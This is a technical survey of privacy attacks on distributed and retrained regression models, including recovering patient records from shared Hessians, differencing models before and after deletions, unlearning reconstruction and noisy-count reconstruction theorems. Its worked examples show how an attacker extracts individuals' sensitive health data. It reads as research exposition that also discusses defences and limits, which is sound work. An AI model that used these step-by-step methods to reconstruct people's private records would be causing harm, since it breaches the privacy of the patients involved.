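The eigenvectors of $H_1H_2^{-1}$ are multiples of the two records, (1, 1) and (1, 3). For two patients, the first Hessian alone would have been enough, as in the earlier example with ages. The same eigenvector method works for ten patients and ten parameters, where the first round does not generally determine the records.

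This derivation applies Jennrich's algorithm to the Hessians of a logistic regression. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) proves that the algorithm recovers hidden vectors from two differently weighted sums of their products, wherever the sums come from.

The method fails if two patients have the same ratio of weights between the two rounds. If the first Hessian comes from the round at zero, where everyone has the same weight, this happens when the two patients have equal weights in the later round. The weight $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the same for a predicted risk of 0.23 as for 0.77, so patients can be confused if their predictions are equal or opposite. When this happens, the coordinator learns only that both records lie in a certain plane. Otherwise the answer is unique, because distinct eigenvalues fix the vectors up to order and scale, as *A randomized algorithm for simultaneously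 diagonalizing symmetric matrices by congruence* (2024) notes. Another round will usually break a tie, because two patients stay confused only if their weights are in the same proportion in every round. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz–Petrov Generalization* (2026) states this condition for the general problem.

Precision matters more here than in the single-round calculations. Vijayaraghavan shows that the algorithm tolerates less error as the vectors come closer to being linearly dependent or their weights closer to being proportional. In the small case above, making the first entry of $H_2$ 1 percent too large changes the recovered results from 1 and 3 to about 0.93 and 2.93. If the coordinator instead uses two late rounds, with weights of 0.24 and 0.16 in one and 0.239 and 0.158 in the next, the same 1 percent error in the later Hessian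 changes the results to about 0.2 and 2.4. An attacker would do best to pair the first round with a late one. Protocols that send unrounded values, as GLORE does, are precise enough for this.

The size condition again applies to the local dataset, so a clinic that contributes ten patients to a ten-parameter model meets it even if the other sites contribute 100,000. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the Hessians of the pooled data, and the method no longer applies.

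### More patients than parameters

At a larger site, the eigenvector calculation still gives an answer, but a wrong one. *Derandomization and absolute reconstruction for sums of powers of linear forms* (2019) quotes a theorem by Horn and Johnson on when two symmetric matrices can be built from one set of vectors with different weights. Two invertible Hessians from a logistic regression always meet the theorem's condition, so the coordinator will find $p$ vectors that reproduce both Hessians exactly, however many patients there are.

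For the four patients with blood-test results of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first two Hessians give two vectors, neither of which is a real record. The first, (1, 1.5), would be a patient with a result of 1.5, and the site has no such patient. The second, (0, 1), starts with a 0, whereas every real record starts with a 1. An attacker would know that these two vectors are not the patients' records, because four times the first entry of the first Hessian is the number of patients, which is four.

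Three or more Hessians can identify somewhat more patients than parameters. In 1977, Kruskal proved a more general uniqueness condition, which Vijayaraghavan also describes. For $R$ Hessians, it covers up to $p + R/2 - 1$ patients, assuming that neither the records nor the weights have any special pattern. With ten parameters and six rounds, that is 12 patients. Kruskal's proof gave no procedure for finding the vectors, but *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz–Petrov Generalization* gives an efficient one.

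The equation count for the same fit allowed up to 39 patients, so neither argument settles the cases between 12 and 39. Kruskal's condition treats the weights as arbitrary unknowns. In a logistic regression, however, the coordinator knows the iterate and therefore exactly how each weight depends on the record, which gives it many more constraints. An attacker could use them by searching numerically for records that fit every round at once. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* suggests such a search for sites with several records, but does not prove that it would find the right ones.

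### Linear regression, where extra rounds soon stop helping

In linear regression, the Hessian is the same at every iterate. If sites use all their records in each step, what they return can reveal at most $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, because the gradient of the squared error depends on the records only through these sums. A site that sends a gradient and a Hessian reveals both sums in one round, while a site that trains locally and returns only its parameters takes more rounds to reveal them.

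Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, worked out how much longer. Suppose a model has one parameter, and a site that receives 0 returns 5. When it later receives 4, it returns 7. Local training on a squared error moves the parameter the same fraction of the way to the site's own best value each time, so the fraction must be one half and the best value must be 10. With $d$ parameters, the same relation is

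$$\theta_{\text{sent}} - \theta_{\text{returned}} = A\,(\theta_{\text{sent}} - \theta^*), \qquad A = I - \left(I - \frac{2\eta}{n}X^\top X\right)^{K},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best fit to that site's data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $K$ the number of local steps. Multiplying both sides by $A^{-1}$ turns this into $d$ linear equations per round. The unknowns are the $d^2$ entries of $A^{-1}$ and the $d$ entries of $\theta^*$, so $d+1$ rounds are enough.

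Diana and colleagues prove this for sites that use all their records in every step and whose data matrix has rank $d$, with any number of local passes. The models sent out must also differ in enough directions for the equations to be independent. The paper constructs a case in which an attacker needs at least on the order of $d$ rounds, so no method can do much better in general. For $d=11$, the attacker usually needs all 12 rounds, even though $A$ is symmetric and so has only $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries. There are as many equations as unknowns after 7 rounds, but the symmetry also makes some of the equations redundant.

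If a site trains on small random batches, the equations hold only approximately, and the bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds observed. One simulation used two sites with 1,024 records each and a model with 11 parameters. The attacker saw 12 of 300 rounds, spaced 20 apart. Larger batches brought the recovered model closer to the site's own best fit. With full batches, the match was almost exact, apart from numerical errors that arose because some equations nearly repeated others. To limit these errors in other experiments, the researchers drew ten million random sets of rounds and kept the one that gave the most stable calculation.

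What the attacker has at this point is a model and not a record. The second stage is attribute inference on one yes-or-no feature. As in the warfarin attack, the attacker tries each possible value in the model, here keeping the one that predicts the person's known outcome better. A guess can be wrong only if the model's error for that person is at least half the size of the feature's coefficient. The share of correct guesses is therefore at least

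$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2},$$

where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the site's data and $\theta_s$ is the coefficient. If smoking adds $20,000 to predicted medical charges and the typical (root-mean-square) error is $5,000, at least 75 percent of guesses about smoking must be right. If the error is $10,000 or more, the bound guarantees nothing. Small sites are at greater risk because a model fitted to a few records tends to fit them closely, which makes $E$ small.

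In tests on linear regressions trained for 300 rounds, the attack correctly inferred whether a person smoked for 94.1 percent of the people at one site in a medical-charges dataset. Using the site's true best-fitting model gave the same result, so the first stage lost no accuracy. An existing gradient-matching attack was right 87.8 percent of the time. The baseline for both attacks is high because most people do not smoke. Even knowing a site's best fit exactly is of little use when the hidden feature barely affects the outcome. For gender in two census datasets, the new attack was right only 59 and 57 percent of the time, about as often as with the true model.

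Diana and colleagues also attacked neural networks, for which they had no exact way to compute the site's best fit. An honest-but-curious attacker used the last model the site returned. A malicious coordinator could instead send the site an adjusted version of the site's previous model in place of the average, so that the site kept training towards its own best fit. After 50 rounds of this, the attack's accuracy for gender rose from 75 to 94 percent in census data from Louisiana and from 56 to 78 percent in national data. In the national data, sites with fewer records were more exposed.

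Most of the 94 percent accuracy in the Louisiana data could come from a fact about each site, which the attack learned from the site's updates, and not from anything specific to each person. The researchers had sorted the records so that at half the sites most men had high incomes and most women low ones, with the reverse at the other half. About 90 percent of each site's records fitted its pattern, so anyone who knew the pattern could have guessed gender from income and been right about 90 percent of the time.

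### Secrets that carry over from one round to the next

Some protocols hide each gradient by adding a random number to it, but reuse that number in every round. Suppose a site's gradient is 12 in one round and 9 in the next, and the site adds a secret 500 to both. An observer sees 512 and 509 and cannot tell what either gradient was, but knows that the gradient fell by 3.

*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* analyses networks of this kind, which have no coordinator. Neighbouring sites exchange secret random values once, at the start, and these values then mask the gradients. Subtracting one round from the next removes the mask. For logistic regression, the difference is

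$$\sum_i \left(\mu_i^{(t+1)}-\mu_i^{(t)}\right)x_i .$$

If the site has one record, dividing the difference between two rounds by its intercept entry still gives the record's features. In every round of a simulated network of 60 sites, the reconstruction error was at the same level with and without a coordinator. The paper therefore finds no privacy gap between the two arrangements for this model, but it does find one for neural networks. This comparison covers only the features. The outcomes $y_i$ are the same in both rounds and cancel out, so the difference alone does not show whether the patient died. The differences also shrink towards zero as the fit converges, so early rounds are the most useful to an attacker.

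In recommendation systems that use matrix factorization, the secret carried from one round to the next is each user's hidden vector $u$. Each film $j$ has a vector $v_j$, and the predicted rating is the product $\langle u, v_j\rangle$. In the federated version, users keep their ratings and vectors on their phones and send the server only the gradients for the films they have rated. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* that two consecutive updates from a user are enough to work out the ratings.

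Leaving out constants, the gradient for film $j$ is

$$G_j = u\,(r_j - \langle u, v_j\rangle),$$

where $r_j$ is the user's rating. All of a user's gradients are multiples of the same vector $u$, so a single round reveals its direction but not its length. If the server knew the length, it could compute the prediction errors and then every rating. With $N$ films and vectors of $D$ entries, there are $N+D$ unknowns, while the gradients, being multiples of one vector, contain only $N+D-1$ independent numbers. The first round is one equation short.

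The second round reveals the length of $u$. Between rounds, the phone updates $u$ from the same prediction errors, using a rule the server knows. For any guess at the length, the server can therefore compute the errors, the user's next vector and the gradients that should arrive next. It adjusts the guess until those gradients match the ones it receives. Reversing the signs of $u$ and of all the ratings leaves every equation unchanged, an ambiguity the paper does not discuss. But film ratings are positive, so the server can reject the solution with negative ratings.

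*Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Masks* (2021) repeats the argument for a version with regularization, a penalty on large values that adds only known terms to the gradient. Both versions assume that the server sees each user's updates separately and knows which films the user rated. Chai and colleagues had users encrypt their gradients so that the server could update the film vectors without decrypting the gradients. The users share the key, so the protection fails if any user gives it to the server.

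## Refitting after a record is added or removed

A clinic publishes the mean age of its 99 patients, which is exactly 50. A new patient joins, and the clinic publishes the new mean, 50.2. Anyone who knows the number of patients can work out that the ages added up to 4,950 before and 5,020 after, so the new patient is 70.

Regressions have the same weakness. A hospital network may refit its model every month, or whenever someone asks it to delete a record. An attacker who sees two finished models can subtract one from the other. This *differencing attack* doesn't require seeing any of the rounds within either fit.

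The new patient was 20 years older than the old mean and moved it by 20/100, or 0.2 years. One record's effect on a mean shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the means are exact, the attacker can undo this by multiplying the change by $n$. But the multiplication also magnifies rounding errors. If the clinic had rounded both means to one decimal place, the attacker's estimate could be wrong by up to 10 years, or by up to 1,000 years at a clinic with 10,000 patients.

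### Subtracting two regressions

Suppose a hospital fits a linear regression by least squares, deletes one record with features $x$ and outcome $y$, and fits the model again. Let $\beta^+$ be the parameters before the deletion and $\beta^-$ the parameters after it. If $C$ is the matrix $X^\top X$ for all the records and $v$ is $X^\top y$ for all of them, the two fits satisfy

$$C\beta^+ = v, \qquad (C - xx^\top)\,\beta^- = v - xy.$$

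Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = (y - x^\top\beta^-)\,x .$$

The factor in brackets on the right is a single number, the refitted model's error on the deleted record. The left-hand side is therefore a multiple of the record, and dividing it by its first entry gives the features, as with the gradient of a single record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues based an attack on this relation in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024).

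For example, four patients with 0, 1, 2 and 3 previous admissions stay in hospital for 1, 2, 3 and 9 days. The fitted model is $\beta^+ = (0, 2.5)$, which predicts 2.5 days per previous admission. After the hospital deletes the fourth patient, the model is $\beta^- = (1, 1)$. The difference $\beta^+ - \beta^-$ is (−1, 1.5), and multiplying it by $C$ gives (5, 15). The deleted patient had 15/5 = 3 previous admissions. The new model predicts 4 days for such a patient, and the first entry, 5, is how many days too low that prediction is, so the stay was 9 days.

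$C$ is a sum over all the records, so it grows with $n$, and the change in the parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. As with the mean, a large dataset hides the record only if the attacker sees imprecise parameters or has an imprecise estimate of $C$.

The coordinator of a distributed logistic regression can recover an added patient's record more easily. Every patient has a weight of 1/4 in the first round, so if a site adds one patient and the network runs the fit again, the site's first Hessian changes by exactly $xx^\top/4$. Suppose the first column of the Hessian, multiplied by four, changes from (400, 24,000) to (401, 24,070). The new patient is 70 years old, and the change in the gradient shows whether that patient died. Secure aggregation does not prevent this if no other site's data changed, because the sum over all sites changes by the same amount.

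### When the attacker knows every other record

An attacker with only one model can still do the subtraction if they know the other training records. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an attacker who knows the model, how its owner trained it and every training record except one. They prove that this attacker can recover the missing record exactly if the model is a generalized linear model (the family that includes linear and logistic regression) with an intercept.

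Their proof uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the optimum. If the owner penalises large parameters with strength $\lambda$ (zero in an ordinary regression), the fitted parameters $\beta$ satisfy

$$\sum_i (\mu_i - y_i)\,x_i + \lambda\beta = 0,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the model's prediction for record $i$. The attacker can compute every term except the one for the missing record. Call the sum of the known terms, including the penalty, $s$. The missing record must cancel it:

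$$(\mu - y)\,x = -s .$$

With $d$ parameters, these are $d$ equations. The missing record has $d$ unknown values, since its first entry is the 1 for the intercept and the rest are $d-1$ features and an outcome. The first equation gives $\mu - y = -s_1$, where $s_1$ is the first entry of $s$, and so

$$x = \frac{s}{s_1}, \qquad y = \mu + s_1 .$$

(The paper's printed formula for $y$ multiplies two terms that should be added, apparently a misprint.)

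The four made-up patients have 0, 1, 2 and 3 risk factors, and the second and fourth died. The finished logistic regression has parameters of about −1.362 and 0.908. An attacker who knows the first three patients' records adds up the model's errors on them and gets 0.204. Multiplying each error by the patient's number of risk factors before adding gives 0.612. The fourth patient therefore had 0.612/0.204 = 3 risk factors. The model predicts a 79.6 percent risk of death for such a patient, and 0.796 + 0.204 = 1, so the patient died.

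Balle and colleagues point out that the attack does not depend on overfitting, because a model that generalises well still has to satisfy the optimality condition, which involves every record. Even if a linear regression has no intercept, an attacker who also knows the missing person's outcome can narrow that person's features down to two candidates.

The result assumes that the fit reached its optimum and that the attacker has precise parameters. With the parameters rounded to −1.36 and 0.91, the attacker in the example would still get 2.98 risk factors, close enough to identify the right number. But with 10,000 known patients and an average weight of 0.2, an intercept that is off by 0.005 would by itself change the sum of their prediction errors by about 10, while the missing patient contributes less than 1. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) works out the corresponding effect for a classifier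 that represents each class by a prototype, roughly the average of its records. In the simplest case, without regularization, its analysis implies that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the prototype becomes noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the recovered record if the class has 100 records, and 100 if it has 10,000.

If the attacker has precise parameters, the number of other records may hardly matter, even for neural networks. Balle and colleagues had no formula for recovering a missing image from a neural network's parameters, so they trained a second network to do it. Raising the number of known photographs from 5,000 to 50,000 made almost no difference to the reconstructions. However, the attack failed when the attacker did not know the network's random initial parameters.

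The attacker must know $n-1$ records, and Balle and colleagues themselves call such an attacker unrealistic. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) leaves the attack out of its comparison because the scenario is so different from common ones. Balle and colleagues argue that a defence that stops this attacker also stops anyone who knows less, and that differential privacy assumes the same attacker. That is a good reason to design defences against the attack, but it doesn't show how often a real attacker could carry it out.

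In a regression, though, the attacker needs only the sum $s$, not the other records themselves. Suppose two hospitals fit a model through a protocol that reveals only the final coefficients. Their gradients sum to zero at the optimum, so each hospital can compute its own gradient and reverse the signs to get the other's. If one hospital contributed a single patient, the other can recover that patient's record from the gradient.

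### Deletion requests

An attacker can use a second release of the model in place of the $n-1$ known records. Privacy laws such as the GDPR give people the right to have their data deleted. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called *machine unlearning*, and the surest method is to retrain without the record. Retraining protects the person from attackers who see only the new model, but anyone who kept the old model can compare the two.

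In the attack by Bertran and colleagues, the attacker has the parameters of both models and a sample of other people's records from the same population, but none of the training data. The attacker uses the sample to estimate $C$. The scale of the estimate doesn't matter, because it cancels in the division.

For logistic regression, the relation between the two models is only approximate. At the old parameters, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so those of the remaining records add up to minus the deleted record's gradient. Treating the refit as one Newton step from the old parameters gives

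$$nH(\beta^+ - \beta^-) \approx (y-\mu)\,x,$$

where $H$ is the average Hessian per record and $\mu$ is the old model's prediction for the deleted record. If a hospital deletes the fourth patient in the risk-factor example, the parameters change from (−1.36, 0.91) to (−0.69, 0). Multiplying the difference by the old Hessian and dividing gives 2.9 risk factors instead of 3, although the deletion removed a quarter of the data.

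Bertran and colleagues deleted one record at a time, fully retrained the model and tried to recover the deleted record. On American census data from three states, they recovered records almost perfectly from ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large parameters) that predict income. These models explained only about 30 percent of the variation in income, so they had hardly memorised the data. Recovery from logistic regressions was less accurate, but many reconstructions were still very similar to the deleted records. The attack also worked on images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, including when the models were fitted to 4,096 random transformations of the pixels. In almost every test, it beat two simpler guesses, the average public record and the public record whose prediction changed the most after the deletion. The exception was a support vector machine (another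 simple classifier) with transformed features, where the second guess did about as well.

The same researchers ran a leading membership inference attack on single models fitted to the census data, and it did little better than chance. A hospital could therefore test its regression model for leaks, find none, and still expose a patient's data when it refits the model after deleting that patient's record on request.

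*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) shows that one site may not need outside data. In the system studied, a fixed network turns images into 512 features, and a coordinator fits a ridge classifier from two sums, corresponding to $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. The coordinator keeps the sums secret but sends out a new classifier after every change. A malicious site submits known changes and observes how the classifier responds. With ten classes, the site could work out the hidden sums from 52 such responses but not from 51. It does this before and after someone else's deletion, then subtracts one set of sums from the other to get the deleted data's contribution.

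In tests on two datasets, the attack found the label of every deleted image when classifiers were sent in double precision. Single precision sharply reduced the recovery of individual records, as expected when one record changes the sums so little. The attack also works only if the coordinator accepts the site's changes and no other site makes changes during that period. Checking that sites own the records they submit would block made-up changes, but a site could still learn from genuine additions.

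Deleting one person's record can also expose people who remain in the dataset. Suppose five people are aged 40, 50, 60, 65 and 70, and a service publishes the median, 60. When the 70-year-old leaves, the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, 50, which is someone else's age. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of example to introduce a much stronger theorem. It describes a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy, but for which exact retraining after each deletion lets an attacker who controls a tiny share of the records reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one by one. The theorem shows that perfect deletion does not guarantee privacy for the people who remain, but the task is artificial, so it does not show that an ordinary regression leaks this much.

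### Which record changed

Having two models also makes membership inference easier. The refitted model is no longer fitted to the deleted record, so its error on that record usually rises, while its average error on the others stays the same or falls. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) tests an attacker who is given two training records, one of which has been deleted, and picks the one whose error rose more. For linear regression, the attacker was right 99.8 percent of the time on both a set of 442 diabetes patients and a set of 506 house-price records, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

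Logistic regression leaked less. The attacker was right 88.3 percent of the time with 150 irises, 80.8 percent with 178 wines, 69.1 percent with 569 breast tumours and 72.9 percent with 5,000 handwritten digits. The smallest dataset leaked most, but these datasets also differ in their features and in how hard they are to classify.

In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression on 1,000 images of clothes and then updated it with 10 more. An attacker who could query only the updated model identified the new images with 52 percent accuracy, barely above chance. Querying both models raised this to 79 percent. The attacker computes a membership score, such as the loss, from each model and takes the difference or ratio of the two. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under plausible conditions, the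 old model does not help if the attacker knows only whether each prediction is right or wrong. The 79 percent figure depends on the generous assumption that the attacker has a mixed set of new and unused images for choosing a cut-off.

A sequence of releases can also reveal when a record entered the data. If the model is trained on patients with a certain disease, that date may be roughly when the person fell ill.

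### Language models and approximate unlearning

Attacks that compare successive releases of a model go back to 2019. Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, found that comparing a language model before and after an update revealed detailed information about changes in its training data. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, used only a model's answers. They sent the same queries to both versions and trained a neural network to reconstruct the added records from the differences in the answers.

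Gao and colleagues showed how an attacker can compare the simplest language models, which predict each word from the previous one or two, before and after a deletion. If the probability of a word pair falls, the pair was in the deleted text, and the attacker can chain such pairs into sentences.

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) made a similar comparison with a large language model, Phi-1.5, which researchers had fully retrained without certain texts. An attacker with only the original model extracted 7 percent of the removed texts, and one with both the original and retrained models extracted 12 percent. Retraining the neural network thus helped the attacker somewhat, but much less than retraining a linear regression does.

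Retraining a large model is expensive, so most owners use *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing parameters to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted data. This can help an attacker, because the change in the parameters comes largely from the data the owner wanted to remove. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and *TRACE* (2026) treats the fragments whose numbers changed as candidates for the deleted text. It then combines them into sequences to which the old model assigns a much higher probability than the new one does. On a standard set of test texts, it recovered 61 to 96 percent of the deleted texts word for word, depending on the model and the unlearning method. The attacker needs the parameters of both models but no part of the texts.

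Images leak in the same way. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that using the unlearned model as well as the original reduced the mean squared error of reconstructed chest X-rays from 0.208 to 0.064. Some unlearning methods also train on the retained data, which mixes that data's influence into the difference between the two models, but *WARP* (2025) describes a way to filter much of it out. When an owner removes a whole class of data, an attacker may be able to infer which class from the model's parameters, according to *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026).

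### When many records change at once

If ten patients join the clinic between two releases, subtracting the means gives only the sum of their ages. For least squares, the same derivation as before gives

$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \sum_j (y_j - x_j^\top\beta^-)\,x_j ,$$

where $j$ runs over the deleted records. This is the same kind of mixture as the gradient of a batch, and a badly predicted patient can dominate it in the same way. Additions and deletions in the same interval can partly cancel, and Quan and Montana note that their attack then recovers only the net change. The informed attacker has the same difficulty, since with two missing records there are more unknowns than equations.

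How well the records are protected therefore depends on how many change between releases, not on the size of the dataset. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with means of $d$ features. An attacker who sees only a single mean over $n$ records can infer membership only if $d$ is much larger than $n$. An attacker who sees the means before and after $t$ new records are added can compute the mean of those $t$ alone, so $d$ need only be much larger than $t$. In their test with images of clothes, increasing the number of new images from 10 to 320 reduced the attacker's accuracy from 79 to 70 percent. With 320 new images, the attacker still had an advantage of 18 percentage points over one without the old model, down from 27 points with 10.

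Gao and colleagues deleted 100 images at a time from neural networks trained on 15,000 to 29,540 images. Their attack was given pairs of images, one deleted and one remaining, and still picked out the deleted one in most cases.

In a distributed regression, the coordinator can subtract Hessians as well as parameters, so larger groups are at risk. Subtracting the first-round Hessian from before a group of patients joins from the one after gives exactly the Hessian that the group would have produced as a separate site. Two patients who join a hospital with 10,000 others are therefore as exposed as the two patients, aged 40 and 70, whose complete records the coordinator recovered from a single round. If only one of the new patients died, that patient's record would again be exposed, however many others joined.

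## Theorems on how leakage depends on rounds and records

A hospital has 100 patients and knows one sensitive fact about each, such as whether the patient has HIV. It never releases a record and only answers questions like "How many of your patients over 40 have HIV?", deliberately adding a small error to each answer. An attacker knows everything about the patients except the sensitive fact.

Dinur and Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that an attacker can rebuild nearly all of the secret column if the hospital answers enough questions and every error in its answers is well below $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of people. This holds however the hospital chooses the errors.

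### Rebuilding a secret column from noisy counts

The attacker asks about random groups, each formed by including each patient with probability one half. The attacker then looks for a column of zeros and ones that agrees with every answer to within $E$, the largest error the hospital makes. At least one such column exists, because the true column meets this condition.

We still need to show that no column that is wrong about many people passes. Suppose a guess is wrong about $m$ people. A random group will contain some of them, and the guess's count for that group will typically be off by $\sqrt m/2$ or more. If this is much larger than $E$, the hospital's answer has a good chance of ruling the guess out. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a chapter of lecture notes, shows that each question rules out a bad guess with probability at least 1/10. The guess therefore survives $20n$ questions with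 probability at most $0.9^{20n}$, which is below $2^{-2n}$. There are only $2^n$ possible columns, so the chance that any bad one survives is below $2^{-n}$. Otherwise, the attacker ends up wrong about at most $256E^2$ people.

Trying all $2^n$ columns would take far too long, so the attacker can let the entries be fractions between 0 and 1, solve a linear program and round the solution.

Dwork and Yekhanin's *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (2008) gave a sharper attack that needs only $n$ fixed questions when $n$ is a power of two; otherwise, the attacker adds imaginary patients to reach one. The attack estimates each person's value from a weighted sum of all the answers, so that most of the errors cancel. Their proof implies that the squared errors of these estimates sum to at most $9E^2$. An estimate rounds to the wrong value only if it is off by at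 least 0.5, which adds at least 0.25 to that sum, so the attacker is wrong about at most $36E^2$ people, whatever the value of $n$.

| | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needed | 128 | 16,384 |
| $\sqrt n$ | 10 | 100 |
| Guaranteed correct if every answer is within 1 | 64% | 99.6% |
| Guaranteed correct if every answer is within 1% of $n$ | 64% | no guarantee |
| Largest error that still guarantees 91% correct | 0.5 people (0.5% of $n$) | 5 people (0.05% of $n$) |

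If both hospitals' answers are off by at most one person, the larger hospital loses a larger share of its secrets, but the attacker needs 128 times as many answers. If the errors are instead a fixed percentage of $n$, the smaller hospital is more exposed. It needs errors of around 10 percent of $n$ to protect its patients, compared with 1 percent for the larger one. Errors that large would spoil many of the smaller hospital's statistics.

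An attacker who gets answers about every possible group can tolerate much larger errors. If each answer is off by at most 5 percent of $n$, the attacker still gets at least 80 percent of the column right. This takes $2^n$ questions, which is too many to ask even for 100 people.

With a realistic number of questions, the $\sqrt n$ threshold cannot be much higher. A hospital could pick a random fifth of its patients, compute every answer from them alone and multiply by five. The errors would be only slightly larger than $\sqrt n$, and no attacker could learn anything about the patients left out. But the patients in the sample might have no protection. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, use a similar example to argue that preventing reconstruction is not the same as preserving privacy.

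*Polynomial-time Attack on Output Perturbation Sanitizers for Real-valued Datasets* (Merener, 2010) extended the theorem to secrets that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled blood-test result. The constants in the central lemma are so large that the lemma does not apply to datasets with fewer than about three million records. This is a weakness of the proof and does not make smaller datasets safer.

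### Rebuilding outcomes from regression estimates

The gradients of a logistic regression also reveal counts of this kind. For a yes-or-no feature, the matching entry of $X^\top y$ is the number of patients who have both the feature and the outcome. An attacker who knows every patient's features and wants the outcomes can get $X^\top y$ in any round, not only the first, by adding $X^\top\mu$ to the gradient.

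The result is the same in every round, so this attacker learns nothing new about the outcomes from extra rounds. A model with ten parameters gives ten equations whether the fit takes one round or fifty, and the attacker needs more models to get more equations. Later rounds would be useful if the secret were one of the features, because it would then affect the weights.

Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, worked out how many. In their setting, someone fits a separate regression of the secret outcome on each feature and publishes all the coefficients. At the optimum the gradient is zero, so each coefficient $\theta_j$ satisfies

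$$\sum_i u_{ij}\, s_i = \sum_i u_{ij}\,\mu_i(\theta_j),$$

where $u_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of person $i$ and $s_i$ is that person's secret. The attacker can compute the right-hand side. Although logistic regression is nonlinear, this leaves a linear equation in the secrets.

For example, suppose there are four patients, only the first of whom died. Three features, coded 1 and −1, have the values (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). A separate logistic regression on each feature, fitted without an intercept, gives a coefficient of about 1.10. From the first coefficient, the attacker works out that there was one more death among the first two patients than among the last two. The other two coefficients give similar equations. The only outcomes that satisfy all three equations are (1, 0, 0, 0), where 1 means death.

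With noisy coefficients, the attacker looks for the secrets that come closest to satisfying all the equations. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that this recovers nearly all the secrets if there are at least $2n$ features and the error in each coefficient is well below $1/\sqrt n$. An error of $e$ in a coefficient can shift the sum over patients by up to $ne$, so this condition keeps the error in each sum well below $\sqrt n$, the same threshold as before. A slower version works even if some fixed fraction of the coefficients are completely wrong. The same approach applies to many other models fitted by minimising a smooth loss.

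For 100 patients, the theorem requires 200 regressions with errors well below 0.1. Rounding the coefficients to two decimal places causes errors of at most 0.005, which would hardly slow the attacker down. For 10,000 patients, it requires 20,000 regressions with errors well below 0.01, and the same rounding might matter.

These conditions fit a study that tests many thousands of genetic markers against a disease one at a time, but not a hospital network that publishes one model with ten parameters. Researchers have attacked genetic data with linear programming. However, the proof assumes that the features are independent random numbers, and neighbouring genetic markers are usually correlated.

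### An upper limit for aggregated updates

A site that wants reassurance needs a theorem of the opposite kind, one that limits what any attacker can learn. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, proved one for FedSGD when the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates. They measured leakage by mutual information, which is the average reduction in the attacker's uncertainty about one user's data, in bits. With $N$ users and batches of $B$ records, the leakage after $T$ rounds is at most

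$$T\left[\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}\right].$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which cannot exceed the number of parameters, and $C$ depends on how the gradients are distributed.

The other users' updates act as noise that hides the target's. If the gradients were exactly normally distributed, the second term would be enough. The first term accounts for departures from normality, which matter less as the sum covers more records. Both terms fall roughly as $1/N$, but larger batches reduce only the first.

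The bound does not depend on the size of the user's own dataset, so it gives weaker protection to users with little data. Elkordy and colleagues estimated that an image of a handwritten digit contains 567 bits. With 20 users and $d^*$ equal to 7,850, the number of parameters in one of their models, the second term is about 290 bits per round. That is 0.04 percent of the information in 1,200 digits but 5 percent of the information in ten. After 20 rounds the total exceeds the information in the ten digits, so the bound no longer guarantees those users any privacy.

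The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every user's records come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for hospitals with different kinds of patients.
- The gradients meet technical conditions that, in the main case, require a smooth loss. This excludes networks with ReLUs.
- The coordinator is honest-but-curious. If some users drop out or collude with it, $N$ counts only the rest.
- Each user computes the update from a random batch. In IRLS, a hospital uses all its patients in every round, so the theorem does not cover it.

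Choosing a random subset of $K$ users in each round makes little difference to the total leakage. Each user takes part in fewer rounds, but fewer other users mask their data in each one, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but this doesn't prove that the leakage does. Someone who spends at most £10 a day has spent at most £300 after 30 days, but may have spent £10 on the first day and nothing since. An attacker never loses information as more updates arrive, but may stop gaining it. In the linear regressions discussed earlier, a site's first gradient and Hessian already reveal everything, but a bound of this form would keep rising. Evidence that leakage grows has to come from measurement, and Elkordy and colleagues measured roughly linear growth in their experiments.

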